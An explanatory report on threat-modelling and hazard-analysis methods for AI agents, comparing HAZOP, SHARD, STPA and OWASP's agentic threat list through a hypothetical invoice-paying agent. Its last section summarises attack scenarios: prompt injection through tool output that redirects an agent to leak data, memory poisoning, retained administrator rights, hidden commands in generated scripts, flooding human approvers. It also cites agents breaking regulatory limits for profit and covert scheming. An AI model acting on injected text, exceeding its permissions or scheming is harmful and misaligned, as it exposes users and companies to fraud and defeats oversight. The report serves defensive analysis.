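# Threat-modelling frameworks for AI agents and the system decompositions they assume

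## How security and safety analysts divide an agent into parts

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses steps and carries them out through tools such as a web browser, a database or a payment system. Because agents act on text that strangers can write, and their actions have effects outside the software, security bodies now publish numbered lists of what can go wrong with them. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, maintains one such list, which it worked out from a reference architecture for agents. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, publishes MAESTRO, which sorts threats by architectural layer. Several groups have adapted STRIDE, a set of six threat categories, such as spoofing and tampering, that Microsoft engineers devised for ordinary software. An analyst still has to apply those categories to the parts of a particular system. A team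 that uses any of these schemes therefore also needs a decomposition, which is a division of the agent into components and interfaces. Interfaces are the points where data or commands pass between two components, or between the agent and the outside world. Teams often adopt the decomposition that comes with the scheme.

### What an agent consists of

The language model only takes in text and produces more text, so it cannot send an email or move money on its own. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards institute, defines an agent system as at least one generative model plus scaffolding software that equips the model with tools. Many engineers call this scaffold the harness.

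*Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (Liu, 2026) describes the cycle that the scaffold repeats. In each round, the scaffold assembles a prompt from standing instructions, the task history and any retrieved material. It sends the prompt to the model and separates the reply into ordinary text and tool calls, which are requests to run a particular function with particular inputs. It then applies its permission rules to each call, executes the calls that pass and appends the results to the history. The context is the text that the model receives in one round. Because the context has limited room, the scaffold sometimes shortens the history by deleting old tool results or having a model summarise them. Memory is whatever the scaffold stores outside the context and brings back later. Some agents can hand part of their work to other agents. Where an action has serious consequences, the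 scaffold may hold the call until a human approver agrees.

The scaffold greatly affects what the system can do. In an early demonstration that Liu cites, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored 48.1% on a coding test on its own and 95.1% when developers wrapped it in an iterative loop. An analysis of the model alone would therefore not describe the system in use.

Published accounts agree on most of what an agent contains but divide it differently. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) names four components, OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025) lists five kinds of deployable component for a single agent, and Liu proposes eight layers. The choice of division matters a great deal, as the examples of memory and the human approver show.

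| Source | Parts | Place of memory | Place of the human approver |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | Model; scaffolding software with tools; sometimes sub-agents | No separate part | No separate part; approvals appear among possible controls |
| Anthropic | Model; harness; tools; environment | No separate part | A rule in the harness, such as "never submit without confirmation" |
| OWASP | Application; agent code that takes the input; models; services, including tools; supporting services | Long-term memory is a supporting service | No separate part |
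| Liu | Eight layers, from the model up to the points where users enter | Split between the layer that builds the context and the layer that keeps session state | Split between the permission layer and the user-facing layer |

Memory is not one of Anthropic's four components, so a team that works from them has to remember to consider it. Some boundaries between components are a matter of preference. OWASP, for example, says that the document stores an agent retrieves text from could count as tools, but it lists them separately to highlight them.

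### The invoice agent

A company might use an agent to handle its supplier invoices. This invoice agent reads suppliers' emails, looks up notes on each supplier in a memory store, plans with a language model, calls a payment tool, and asks a human to approve sums above 1,000 euros. It has six interfaces: email to model, memory to model, model to payment tool, tool result to model, model to approver, and approver to agent. The last carries the approver's yes or no back to the scaffold, which releases or drops the payment. Similar agents appear in OWASP's worked examples, which include an agent that processes expense claims and an office assistant that an attacker induces to replace a vendor's bank details with the attacker's.

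Those six interfaces reflect a choice about how to divide the agent. They leave out the standing instructions that the company's developers wrote and the route by which notes get into the memory store.

### Threats and hazards

Threat modelling is how security professionals look for security problems before an attacker finds them. Fifteen practitioners set out its principles in the Threat Modeling Manifesto, which defines it under *What is threat modeling?* as analysing *representations* of a system, such as drawings or descriptions, to highlight concerns about security and privacy. Practitioners organise this work around four questions.

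The first question is "What are we working on?" *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024) traces the wording to work between 2006 and 2014. Shostack notes that teams answer this question with a data flow diagram so often that many people call it the threat model diagram, but he also accepts state machines or a whiteboard sketch. For the invoice agent, the list of six interfaces would be enough. Threat lists help answer the second question, "What can go wrong?" The third, "What are we going to do about it?", covers the usual risk management options of reducing, eliminating, accepting or transferring the risk.

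The Manifesto's last question is "Did we do a good enough job?", though Shostack prefers "good" to "good enough". He includes the quality of the system model in the review, and over the longer term he would look for fewer penetration test findings and fewer incidents, but that evidence arrives late. Users of a ready-made threat list for agents also face a difficulty, because the list's answer to the second question depends on an answer to the first that they did not work out for themselves.

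Hazard analysis comes from industries such as chemicals, aviation and nuclear power. The analyst states what a part of the system should do, then looks for departures from that, whatever the cause. HAZOP, one of the established methods, supplies fixed guidewords for finding them. In security, a threat normally has an attacker behind it, whereas a hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, notes that traditional safety methods tie hazards to component failure. STPA, a newer method that maps who or what controls each process, instead defines a hazard as a set of conditions that leads to a loss in a worst-case environment.

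Suppose the invoice agent pays the same invoice twice. A threat modeller asks who would gain from the second payment and how they could cause it. A hazard analyst starts from the loss, a payment that was not owed, and looks for possible causes. An attacker could have forged a reminder, but the payment tool could also have timed out and run again, an honest supplier could have attached the old invoice to a new email, or the model could have misread the history.

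Security and safety analysis overlap. NIST's notice is about security, but it lists hostile data and planted backdoors alongside the risk that an *uncompromised* model behaves harmfully, for instance by meeting its objective as literally stated while defeating the purpose.

### Only named parts get examined

Security and safety analysts both ask what can go wrong at each part of a system, so they can only examine parts that somebody has named. This limit is easiest to see in a tool that automates the work. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes such a tool for STPA. A language model first proposes the losses to avoid, the hazards, and a control structure, which is a map of the controllers and the commands they issue. Ordinary code then creates exactly one slot for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe command. STPA has four types: the command is missing, is given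 and causes harm, comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or lasts for the wrong duration. The model must fill each slot or justify why the type does not apply.

So a map with ten commands yields forty slots, and the language model cannot skip one without leaving a visible blank. But if the map omits an eleventh command, the analysis also omits that command's four slots and leaves no blank to show they are missing. The guarantee that no slot is skipped therefore covers only the commands on the map, which the language model drew.

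Shostack would still divide systems into parts, because he argues that each team deals best with threats to the part it is working on. He grants that some threats are visible only in the whole system, but adds that the wider the view, the smaller the share of findings anyone can act on. The Manifesto recommends drawing several representations of a system, since no single one is ideal and others may expose different problems. Mylius goes further and argues that analysts cannot, in practice, understand a complex system's failures by splitting it into components, because some of its properties emerge from the interactions between them.

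Much of this disagreement comes from different purposes. A team that wants a useful list of things to fix this month can use a partial decomposition of the agent, but a team that wants to state that it has found every relevant hazard can use one only if it can defend that choice.

### Designed and imposed decompositions

How far anyone can defend a decomposition depends on where it came from. A designed decomposition is drawn up before the system exists and guides its construction. Engineers, for example, draw the pipes and valves of a chemical plant, and builders work from the drawing. A line on the drawing corresponds to a pipe with a stated purpose, direction and rate of flow, so instruments can detect departures from what the engineers intended. An imposed decomposition is one that an analyst applies to an existing system because the division helps with the analysis.

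Developers wrote the invoice agent's payment tool, memory store and approval step as separate pieces of code with defined inputs. But "planning", "reasoning" and "goals" are names for things the model does, and nobody built a planning module that a team could take out and inspect. OWASP lists planning and reasoning, memory, and tool use as the core capabilities of an agent, but says that they "do not inherently translate into standalone, deployable components" unless a developer designs them that way. It adds that most deployments build these capabilities into the software itself. OWASP still uses its reference architecture to identify threats, including one in which an attacker exploits weaknesses in the agent's planning and goal-setting. Liu likewise offers the eight layers as a way to organise functions that recur across systems, and says they are not a formal standard.

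Developers can specify what a model should send to a payment tool (an amount, an account, an invoice number), log what it sends, and reject a payment larger than the invoice. There is no comparable message between "planning" and "reasoning" for a filter to check.

Even designed boundaries can stop keeping data separate once the data has crossed them. Emails, memory notes and tool results reach the invoice agent through three separate interfaces, which a diagram would show as three arrows, but the scaffold then joins them into one context. OWASP attributes the manipulation of an agent's goals to this lack of separation between data and instructions, so a team that analyses the arrows one by one still has to consider what happens when the inputs are combined.

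A plant drawing also fixes in advance what the plant will do. Liu distinguishes workflows, in which the developer writes the sequence of steps and the model fills designated places in it, from harness-style agents, in which the code only sets the conditions under which the model may choose its own steps. Many production systems combine the two. An analyst can check every step of a workflow before it runs, but a harness-style agent has no complete list of steps to check. *ARGOS* (2026), a paper on robot safety, makes a similar argument about machines that take spoken or written orders. Automated hazard analysis starts from a fixed list of functions such as "Navigate" and "Lift", so it fails when open-ended instructions create new behaviour on the spot. It is easy to list the invoice agent's one payment tool, but much harder to list the ways the model might use it after an instruction such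 as "settle whatever is outstanding before Friday".

### Why a safety case depends on the list

These questions matter most when someone has to argue that a system is safe. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) write that safety cases were formally introduced in the British nuclear industry in 1965, and that engineers keep them up to date from early development until they retire the system. The argument rests on identifying hazards and assessing their risks.

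A safety case has to show that the developers have each listed hazard under acceptable control and that the list includes every relevant hazard. Tests and safeguards can support the first claim but do little for the second, which depends on how the analysts compiled the list.

An example from frontier AI shows how the second claim can be left out. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), assessors reviewed an argument that a model could not cause harm by scheming (covertly pursuing its own aims) because it lacked stealth and awareness of its own situation. They were surprised that this part of the case did not prove that *every* path to harm requires those two abilities. They noted that engineers of safety-critical systems commonly list hazards and risk pathways first, then divide the argument among them. The complete case fixed the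 problem by adding a breakdown of the risk pathways and further controls.

Mylius examined how AI developers find hazards. Their published safety frameworks mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but described no systematic method. Without one, he argues, a safety case cannot give high assurance that no significant risk has been missed. Developers have since moved towards safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, holds that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treats full safety cases as an aspiration, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. OpenAI's later *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists safety cases among the processes the company had introduced.

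Researchers disagree about whether adopting the form of a safety case also brings its substance. Feakins and colleagues object that safety cases for frontier AI tend to rely on tests at the end of development, whereas an aircraft engine is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development. They warn of "paper safety", in which writers use the document merely to confirm what they had already decided. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose views are discussed by both Mylius and Feakins and colleagues, doubts that companies will produce high-assurance cases at all and would rather they concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case consists of gathering evidence about risks throughout development.

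That reply is persuasive but incomplete, because evidence has to be about particular risks, and the decomposition influences which risks anyone thinks to study. The invoice agent's developers could treat and thoroughly document every threat they found at all six interfaces. Their safety case would still have to give a reason to believe that nothing harmful enters through a seventh, such as the unlisted route by which notes get into memory.

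## How HAZOP guidewords produce deviations and what coverage they claim

HAZOP, the hazard and operability study, is the process industries' attempt to supply such a reason. The chemical company ICI developed it in the 1960s after reviewing how it checked plant designs. ICI had concluded that the quality of these checks depended too heavily on who was on the team, so it wanted a more formal procedure. According to ASEMS Online's *HAZOP*, guidance from the UK Ministry of Defence, the wider chemical industry adopted the method after the Flixborough disaster, which killed 28 people.

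A HAZOP team uses guidewords such as NO, MORE and LATE to look for departures from what each section of a plant should do, rather than working from a list of known accidents. IEC 61882 is the international standard for the method. BSI's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2001), the British printing, reproduces the first edition word for word. A second edition replaced the first in 2016.

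### From drawing to worksheet

A study needs a detailed drawing, usually a piping and instrumentation diagram that shows the plant's pipes, valves and instruments. BSI recommends holding the study just before the design is frozen, when the drawing can answer the team's questions and engineers can still change the plant. The team includes the designer, someone who knows how the plant will operate, other specialists, and a leader who is not closely associated with the project. They work through the following steps:

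1. Divide the drawing into nodes. A node is the section that the team examines at one time, such as the pipework between two tanks. It has to be small enough for the team to define its purpose adequately, and dangerous systems usually need smaller nodes.
2. State the design intent of the node, for example to move a certain liquid at a certain rate.
3. List the parameters that describe this intent, such as flow, pressure, temperature and composition.
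4. Combine each parameter with each guideword. NO and flow, for instance, give the deviation "no flow".
5. For each credible deviation, look backwards for causes and forwards for consequences, and note any safeguards. The team records the hazard even if a safeguard already exists.
6. Agree on actions and name the person responsible for each.

BSI calls a node a "part" and a parameter an "element" or "characteristic". Primatech's *Comparison of First and Second Editions of HAZOP Application Guide, IEC 61882* (2017), a white paper from a process safety consultancy, explains that the standard introduced these terms so that it would also suit other industries.

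The Ministry of Defence guidance gives an example in which a tanker refuels a ship at sea. The node runs from the tanker to the ship's tank and includes a pump, a filter, a hose and several manual valves. Its design intent is to transfer fuel at 500 litres per minute, with a pressure of at most 3 bar above atmospheric at the pump outlet. Part of the worksheet reads roughly as follows:

| Deviation | Cause | Consequence | Safeguard | Action |
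|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flow | Closed valve before the pump | Pump runs dry and may leak; possible fire | Operator training; local stop button | Fit a cut-out for dry running |
| No flow | Closed valve after the pump | Pump overheats and may leak | As above; valve normally open | Write a checklist of valve positions |
| Reverse flow | Siphoning when the operator disconnects the hose | Fuel spills on the ship and perhaps into the sea | Operator closes the valve first | Fit a non-return valve |
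| More flow | Burst hose or pipe | Fuel enters the sea; possible fire | Hose and pipe rating of 7 bar, well above pump pressure | Prepare a spill response; review fire-fighting equipment |

The guideword NO only prompted the team to consider an absence of flow. The engineers had to identify the closed valves themselves, along with a third cause, a blocked line or filter.

The burst hose also doesn't quite fit "more flow". More fuel leaves the pump, but less reaches the ship, so another team might have found the same accident under LESS. Rushton, Gowers and colleagues, in *Hazard and Operability Study of Offshore Installations*, regard this kind of overlap as a strength, since a team that misses a scenario once gets another chance to find it. They also warn that the repetition can bore people and make them less interested in suggesting causes.

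### The eleven guidewords

IEC 61882 has seven basic guidewords and four for time and order. In the table below, the plant examples extend the refuelling case, and the last column gives BSI's interpretations for computer-based systems.

| Guideword | Meaning | Refuelling example | Data or control signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| NO | The intention fails completely | No fuel reaches the ship | No signal passes |
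| MORE | Quantitative increase | Pressure in the hose is too high | Data rate is too high |
| LESS | Quantitative decrease | Fuel flows too slowly | Data rate is too low |
| AS WELL AS | Something additional | Water enters with the fuel | A spurious signal is present |
| PART OF | Something missing | Only some of the fuel arrives | The signal is incomplete |
| REVERSE | Logical opposite | Fuel siphons back | Normally not relevant |
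| OTHER THAN | Complete substitution | The tanker delivers the wrong fuel | The signal is incorrect |
| EARLY | Too soon by the clock | Pumping starts ahead of schedule | The signal arrives too soon |
| LATE | Too late by the clock | Pumping starts behind schedule | The signal arrives too late |
| BEFORE | Too soon in a sequence | The pump starts before the valves are open | The signal comes too early in the sequence |
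| AFTER | Too late in a sequence | The operator closes the valve after disconnecting the hose | The signal comes too late in the sequence |

For a simple physical quantity, the guidewords cover nearly every possible deviation. If the flow in a pipe at a given moment is not what the designer intended, it must be absent, too high, too low or backwards. This is the core of HAZOP's coverage argument. Rushton and colleagues credit the method with considering a highly complete set of deviations, which could then lead to a similarly complete set of hazards.

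The argument is weaker for qualities that have no scale. OTHER THAN covers anything that happens in place of the intention, so it logically covers everything the other guidewords leave out, but it gives the team little help in thinking of examples. Interpretations of it also differ. BSI's example is the transfer of the wrong material, while Pumfrey (1999), in *The Principled Design of Computer System Safety Analyses*, gives any state other than normal operation, such as start-up, shutdown or maintenance. A team that followed only BSI's example could complete the OTHER THAN row without discussing start-up.

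### Counting the deviations

BSI describes the study of a node as a matrix, with the guidewords as rows and the parameters as columns. The number of candidate deviations in a whole design is therefore

D = g × (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N) − m

where g is the number of guidewords, N is the number of nodes, p₁ to p_N are the numbers of parameters at each node, and m is the number of pairs that have no sensible meaning. If the refuelling team chose flow, pressure and temperature as its parameters, it would start with 3 × 11 = 33 pairs. It would then strike out pairs such as REVERSE temperature. A plant with 50 nodes of this size would have 1,650 pairs before any deletions.

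Wu and Lind's 2017 review, *Combining empirical knowledge and first principles qualitative and quantitative models in HAZOP*, reports that a group of specialists may need five or six hours to complete a HAZOP of a single diagram, and six to eight weeks for a major new refinery unit.

The formula gives the number of prompts a team has to consider, not the number of hazards. BSI notes that one pair can have several sensible interpretations, all of which the team should list, and that different pairs can lead to the same interpretation. Each deviation can also have several causes, as "no flow" did on the tanker.

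A team that follows the procedure will not skip any cell in the grid, but an outsider can check this only if the team has written an entry for every cell. BSI calls this full recording and distinguishes it from recording by exception, where the team writes down only the problems it finds. In a record by exception, a missing entry could mean that the team discussed "reverse flow" and found no problem, or that it never discussed it. Pumfrey writes that engineers no longer consider recording by exception appropriate for most studies.

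A full worksheet is only limited evidence of careful thought. Smith and Harrison, in *Measuring reuse in hazard analysis*, observe that analysts who aim for exhaustive coverage commonly copy and paste earlier entries, which sometimes makes the analysis less rigorous. The omitted pairs also need scrutiny, because under the 2016 edition the study leader generally decides in advance which pairs apply. Primatech accepts this as standard practice but wants the team to be able to suggest further interpretations, since otherwise one person's judgement would set the limits of the study.

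### What the grid takes for granted

BSI says that for a study to be comprehensive, the parameters must cover all relevant aspects of the design intent and the guidewords must cover all deviations. Wu and Lind reproduce a list of 17 ways a study can fall short, drawn from a fault tree analysis of the HAZOP process itself. A fault tree works backwards from an unwanted event to the combinations of causes that could produce it. The list links many of the 17 to accidents that the US Chemical Safety Board investigated, and these cases show how the assumptions behind the grid fail in practice.

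**The nodes have to cover the design.** BSI warns that a HAZOP considers only what appears on the drawing. In one case on the list, a release of oleum (a fuming form of sulphuric acid), the diagram omitted an emergency power supply, and the review team lacked information on the hazards of using that supply to transfer oleum. As a partial remedy, the 2016 edition proposes that teams can add general prompts not tied to any one parameter, such as "access" and "maintenance", and finish with a common-sense check against a checklist.

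A deviation is a departure from the design intent, so the team cannot recognise one if nobody has said what the node should do. BSI observes that most documented intents cover only basic functions under normal conditions and rarely mention conditions such as severe vibration or voltage surges. Primatech says there is no universal standard for what an intent should specify, and that teams which define it incompletely will miss scenarios. According to Wu and Lind, the safe operating limits at a BP Amoco plant had not been identified, which leaves MORE and LESS without a clear threshold.

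A HAZOP team can fill in every cell of its grid and still miss a hazard if the grid lacks the relevant parameter or guideword. BSI concedes that the choice of what to examine within a node is partly subjective. The review for a Sterigenics facility left out a key variable because it included no scenarios for explosive concentrations. US regulators cited Formosa Plastics for leaving out important guidewords for batch processes.

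**The team has to recognise causes and consequences.** At Chevron's Richmond refinery, the review did not identify sulfidation corrosion, in which sulphur compounds eat away at steel pipework, as a failure mechanism. At T2 Laboratories, the people responsible understood the chemical reaction poorly or not at all. Guidewords cannot make up for missing knowledge, though they may prompt a question that leads the team to consult a specialist.

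A HAZOP also examines one node, and usually one deviation, at a time. BSI acknowledges that a serious hazard may involve several parts of a system interacting, and recommends other techniques, such as fault trees, for those cases. A deviation in one node may have its cause in another, so the team should trace it across the drawing, but according to the 2001 text, "in practice this is frequently not done". STPA is partly a response to this weakness.

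### "Complete coverage" and "no guarantee"

The Ministry of Defence guidance makes a far stronger claim than the standard. It states that the guidewords "ensure complete coverage of all possible problems" while leaving room for imagination. It also lists as an advantage that HAZOP should identify all hazardous deviations from the design intent.

BSI's text more cautiously describes the guidewords as a way to stimulate imaginative thinking and so maximise the *chances* of completeness. Its section on limitations says that there can be "no guarantee that all hazards or operability problems will be identified", and that the study of a complex system should therefore not depend entirely on HAZOP. Primatech's account of the notable changes in 2016 includes rewordings of several other limitations, but not of this one. The contents page of IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016)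 lists the guideword tables as "examples", which suggests that teams can add to the eleven words. The 2001 edition already allowed additional guidewords if the team agreed on them before the examination began.

The Ministry's claim is defensible in a narrow form. If the nodes, intents and parameters are right, the guidewords cover the ways a simple quantity can depart from its intended value. But people must also recognise the causes and consequences of each deviation. ASEMS Online says further down the same page that success depends on the leader and the team's knowledge, and that the method focuses on single failures. The guidewords therefore cannot *ensure* coverage of all possible problems, and a safety case that quoted the claim without these limits would be misleading.

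### How much HAZOP teams miss

Researchers cannot directly measure how many hazards a HAZOP team misses, because they would need a complete list of the plant's hazards, and teams run HAZOPs because they have no such list. The available evidence comes from comparing one review with another, from surveys of practice, and from accidents.

The most direct figures come from the Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy that leads HAZOPs. At several sites, it had two equally expert teams study the same unit. Their findings overlapped by 80%, and each team missed 5% of the major accident scenarios that the other found. The consultancy does not give the number of sites or publish the data with this claim, so the figures are best treated as a rough indication.

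They are probably also optimistic. If the two teams' omissions were independent, the chance of both missing a given major scenario would be 0.05 × 0.05, or one in 400. But similar experts using the same method on the same plant are likely to miss similar things. If the drawings leave out a piece of equipment, both teams may miss it, and comparing their results would not reveal the error. So 5% is closer to a lower bound on what an expert team misses than to an estimate of the total.

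The consultancy generally favours HAZOP, but only if the leader and team are experienced, the drawings are reasonably up to date, and the team studies start-up, shutdown and online maintenance separately. It reports that 70 to 80% of major accidents happen during non-routine operation, yet over 80% of the thousands of HAZOPs it has audited do not cover such operation properly. If these figures are even roughly right, an ordinary HAZOP misses far more than the paired teams did, mostly because its scope is too narrow. *Comparing PHA Review Techniques*, an oil and gas case study, used a related design, comparing the results of real HAZOPs with those of a separate "cold eyes" review. It starts from the observation that investigations keep finding hazards that earlier reviews had not recognised, while a "check the box" mentality persists.

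Rushton and colleagues surveyed ten offshore operators about how they used HAZOP, interviewing contacts at seven and sending a questionnaire to all ten. The survey was part of a study for the British safety regulator on the role of HAZOP in offshore safety cases. A large majority had modified the chemical industry's guidelines, and only a minority recorded an entry for every guideword. Most saw HAZOP as evidence of good engineering practice within a safety case, but only a small minority saw it as a source of *all* process-related accident scenarios. The sample was small and chosen for variety, so it cannot establish how common these views were, but it suggests that experienced users did not necessarily share the strongest claims for the method.

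The accident cases that Wu and Lind list show that reviews of real plants have missed serious hazards, and they help explain why. They cannot provide a miss rate, because nobody knows how many hazards the same reviews caught or how many missed hazards have yet to cause an accident. *Assessing the completeness of safeguard identification in hazards and operability (HAZOP) studies*, a more recent study of Indonesian oil and gas facilities, proposes judging a HAZOP by a measure that is easier to obtain, namely how completely it identifies safeguards. This is useful for checking a worksheet, but a team could list every safeguard for the hazards it found and still overlook other hazards.

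### Guidewords for software and messages

HAZOP was not developed for software, but it transfers fairly easily. Pumfrey points out that HAZOP usually starts with the flows between components, whereas most safety techniques start with the ways a component can fail. In software those flows are data, so BSI accepts data flow diagrams as a basis for studying programmable systems. Many threat modellers draw the same diagrams.

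The UK Ministry of Defence's *Hazop Studies on Systems Containing Programmable Electronics Part 1* (1996), also known as Defence Standard 00-58, set requirements for such studies. Part 2, DEFSTAN's *HAZOP Studies on Systems Containing Programmable Electronics* (2000), gives guidance, with separate sections on guidewords and on attributes, which play the role of parameters. The standard was superseded in 2004.

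Pumfrey's own variant, SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design), replaces the process guidewords with five that suit messages:

- Omission: an intended message does not arrive.
- Commission: a message arrives that nobody intended.
- Early: the message arrives too soon.
- Late: the message arrives too late.
- Value: the message arrives, but its content is wrong.

A message that should arrive can fail to arrive, arrive too early, arrive too late, or arrive with the wrong content. The only other possibility is a message that should not have arrived at all. These five categories are therefore complete for a single message, in the same sense as the guidewords for flow in a pipe. Pumfrey evaluated SHARD in large case studies and industrial trials, and revised the guidewords during them.

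Analysts still have to follow a deviation from one interface to the next, because its type can change along the way. An example from elsewhere in the thesis is a car's speed sensor. If the sensor sends no signal, the software calculates the speed as zero. The electronic gearbox may then select too low a gear, which could lock the wheels. In SHARD's terms, an omission at the first interface has become a wrong value at the second, where a message arrives and may look normal.

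An agent's interfaces also carry messages, so the five words apply to them directly. They work best where developers can say what a correct message contains, as with the invoice agent's calls to its payment tool. A supplier's email is much harder to analyse because it is free text with no single correct value. "Value" covers an email with hidden instructions that redirect a payment, but a team that had never heard of this attack would not think of it from the guideword alone. The team would need prior knowledge of how attackers use text against language models, which the published threat lists are meant to collect.

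## OWASP's agentic threat list and the six questions that select from it

OWASP's *Agentic AI* gives a numbered list of known ways to attack agents and six yes-or-no questions that help a team pick out the threats relevant to its own agent. The first version appeared in February 2025. Torkura (2025) counted 15 threats, T1 to T15, in a slide deck that April. Version 1.1, from December 2025, has 17. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, who help lead OWASP's work on agents, report in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* that Microsoft and Amazon Web Services refer to the list or build it into products.

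### An architecture without a method

OWASP starts from a reference architecture for a single agent. An application contains the agent's code and acts for a user, often outside the user's session. The code takes in text, and sometimes files, images or sound, and calls one or more language models to reason about this input. The software framework can call tools and other services directly, or the model can write out a function call and return it for the agent to execute. Supporting services hold long-term memory and other data, such as the documents an agent searches.

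The multi-agent architecture combines several of these agents with messages between them and, in some systems, a coordinating agent that assigns work. OWASP also describes ten recurring patterns, such as an agent that critiques its own output or one that works under human oversight, to give teams a shared vocabulary.

OWASP writes that "we do not follow a specific methodology" and instead uses the reference architecture to identify and explain threats. It considers methods such as STRIDE rooted in traditional software vulnerabilities, so analysts have to extend them for AI. It calls MAESTRO a comprehensive extension, but MAESTRO also covers ordinary application and machine learning threats, and OWASP wanted to concentrate on threats specific to agents. It also worries that methodologies put off newcomers. OWASP advises readers to choose a methodology that suits their organisation, and its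 separate guide to multi-agent systems uses MAESTRO.

A HAZOP team can trace each deviation to the node, parameter and guideword that produced it, and another team can repeat the steps. OWASP gives no comparable rule for deriving threats from its architecture. It says the taxonomy draws on earlier work by NIST, the Cloud Security Alliance, academics and vendors, so the 17 entries are pooled expert knowledge, and their number depends on what the contributors knew and chose to include.

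### The six questions

OWASP calls the questions a decision path. The table gives them in slightly shortened form.

| Question | Threats listed under it |
|---|---|
| 1. Does the agent independently determine the steps needed to achieve its goals? | T6 Intent Breaking and Goal Manipulation; T7 Misaligned and Deceptive Behaviors; T8 Repudiation and Untraceability |
| 2. Does it rely on stored memory for decision-making? | T1 Memory Poisoning; T5 Cascading Hallucination Attacks |
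| 3. Does it act through tools, system commands or external integrations? | T2 Tool Misuse; T3 Privilege Compromise; T4 Resource Overload; T11 Unexpected RCE and Code Attacks; T16 Insecure Inter-Agent Protocol Abuse; T17 Supply Chain Compromise |
| 4. Does the system rely on authentication to verify users, tools or services? | T9 Identity Spoofing and Impersonation |
| 5. Does it require human engagement to achieve its goals or function effectively? | T10 Overwhelming Human in the Loop; T15 Human Manipulation |
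| 6. Does it rely on multiple interacting agents? | T12 Agent Communication Poisoning; T13 Rogue Agents in Multi-Agent Systems; T14 Human Attacks on Multi-Agent Systems |

The six questions only partly follow the architecture. The first three cover planning, memory and tool use, and the last separates single-agent from multi-agent systems. The other two cover authentication and the human approver, neither of which is on OWASP's list of deployable components, so a team that worked only from that list could overlook three threats.

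**Planning.** In T6, an attacker changes the agent's goal, often through prompt injection, which is text that a model follows as an instruction although its author had no authority to give one. In one OWASP scenario, a tool returns output with hidden instructions, and the agent treats them as part of its goal and sends sensitive data to an outsider. In another, the attacker adds small sub-goals over time, so the plan drifts while the reasoning still looks sound. T7 includes harmful strategies that an agent develops without malicious input, such as a trading agent breaking regulatory limits to reach a profit target. T8 concerns missing records, as when an attacker exploits weak logging in a financial system so that it records fraudulent transactions incompletely or not at all.

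**Memory.** Stored memory lets an attack outlast the session in which it took place. In OWASP's example of T1, an attacker repeats a false pricing rule to a travel-booking agent until it remembers chartered flights as free. The attacker then books them without paying. T5 covers plausible falsehoods that spread and grow as the system reuses them. In a medical scenario, an attacker plants a false treatment guideline in an AI's responses, and later recommendations build on it and become more dangerous.

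**Tools.** This question covers six threats, more than any other. Tool misuse (T2) and privilege compromise (T3) differ in whether the agent stays within its permissions. If an attacker manipulates a booking agent into reserving 500 seats instead of one, that is tool misuse, because the agent had permission to reserve seats. If an attacker gets an agent to take on temporary administrator rights for troubleshooting and then exploits a misconfiguration to keep them, that is privilege compromise.

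T4 covers attempts to exhaust an agent's resources, for example by sending a security agent inputs that take so much analysis that it falls behind on real threats. In T11, which includes remote code execution (RCE), the attacker gets the agent to produce or run harmful code. OWASP's example is a server-management agent that writes set-up scripts containing hidden commands to extract secrets and disable logging.

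T16 and T17 are new in version 1.1. T16 concerns weaknesses in shared protocols such as the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which connects agents to one another. For instance, an attacker could put a misleading description in a shared tool registry so that an agent calls the wrong tool and leaks data. OWASP illustrates T17 with a real case in which an attacker added a prompt to the code repository of Amazon's Q coding agent, instructing it to wipe users' systems. Amazon unknowingly published the prompt in an update, but it failed to run as intended.

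**Authentication.** OWASP lists only T9 here, with six scenarios. In one, an attacker finds an agent's long-lived access token in badly configured cloud storage. The attacker can then act as the agent across the company's systems, bypassing the conversation and its safeguards, until someone revokes the token.

**Human involvement.** An attacker can exploit human overseers by exhausting their attention (T10) or abusing their trust (T15). In OWASP's expense-claims example of T10, an attacker triggers thousands of low-priority approval requests until reviewers start approving high-value frauds without looking. In T15, a compromised assistant might tell a user to install a security update from a link that leads to a phishing site.

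Three threats apply to systems with multiple agents. In T12, an attacker corrupts the messages between agents, for example to produce false reconciliation reports that hide unauthorised withdrawals. In T13, one of the agents is malicious or compromised, such as one that poses as the agent responsible for financial approvals. In T14, a human attacker exploits the way agents delegate to each other, for example by passing a request back and forth between two agents until the system treats the request as already checked and grants it.

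A team can also use its answers to find defences, which OWASP groups into six playbooks that match the questions. The memory playbook, for example, recommends checking information before storing it, recording where it came from, and keeping snapshots so that developers can restore an earlier state. Privilege compromise and protocol abuse each appear in two playbooks, but the other 15 threats appear in only one. So a team that skips a question may miss the matching defences.

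### What a "no" removes

If the team answers "no" to a question, it can presumably leave out the threats listed under that question. OWASP does not say this explicitly, but the questions would otherwise serve little purpose. In the order of the table, the six questions have three, two, six, one, two and three threats listed under them.

Each threat falls under exactly one question, so if a team wrongly answers "no", no other question will bring up the threats it skipped. HAZOP's guidewords overlap, so a hazard missed under one may be caught under another. OWASP's scenarios also overlap somewhat. T2, for instance, includes tool misuse through poisoned memory, so a team that wrongly answered "no" to the memory question could still find that attack under tools.

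T5 is harder to recover. Suppose the company removes the invoice agent's memory store, so the agent starts each invoice with an empty history. The team answers "no" to the memory question and strikes out T1 and T5. A supplier then sends an invoice for 900 euros. The model wrongly treats this as the first of three instalments and writes that into its plan. When the agent later checks its payments against the plan, they match. It pays 900 euros three times, and because each payment is below 1,000 euros, no human approver sees them.

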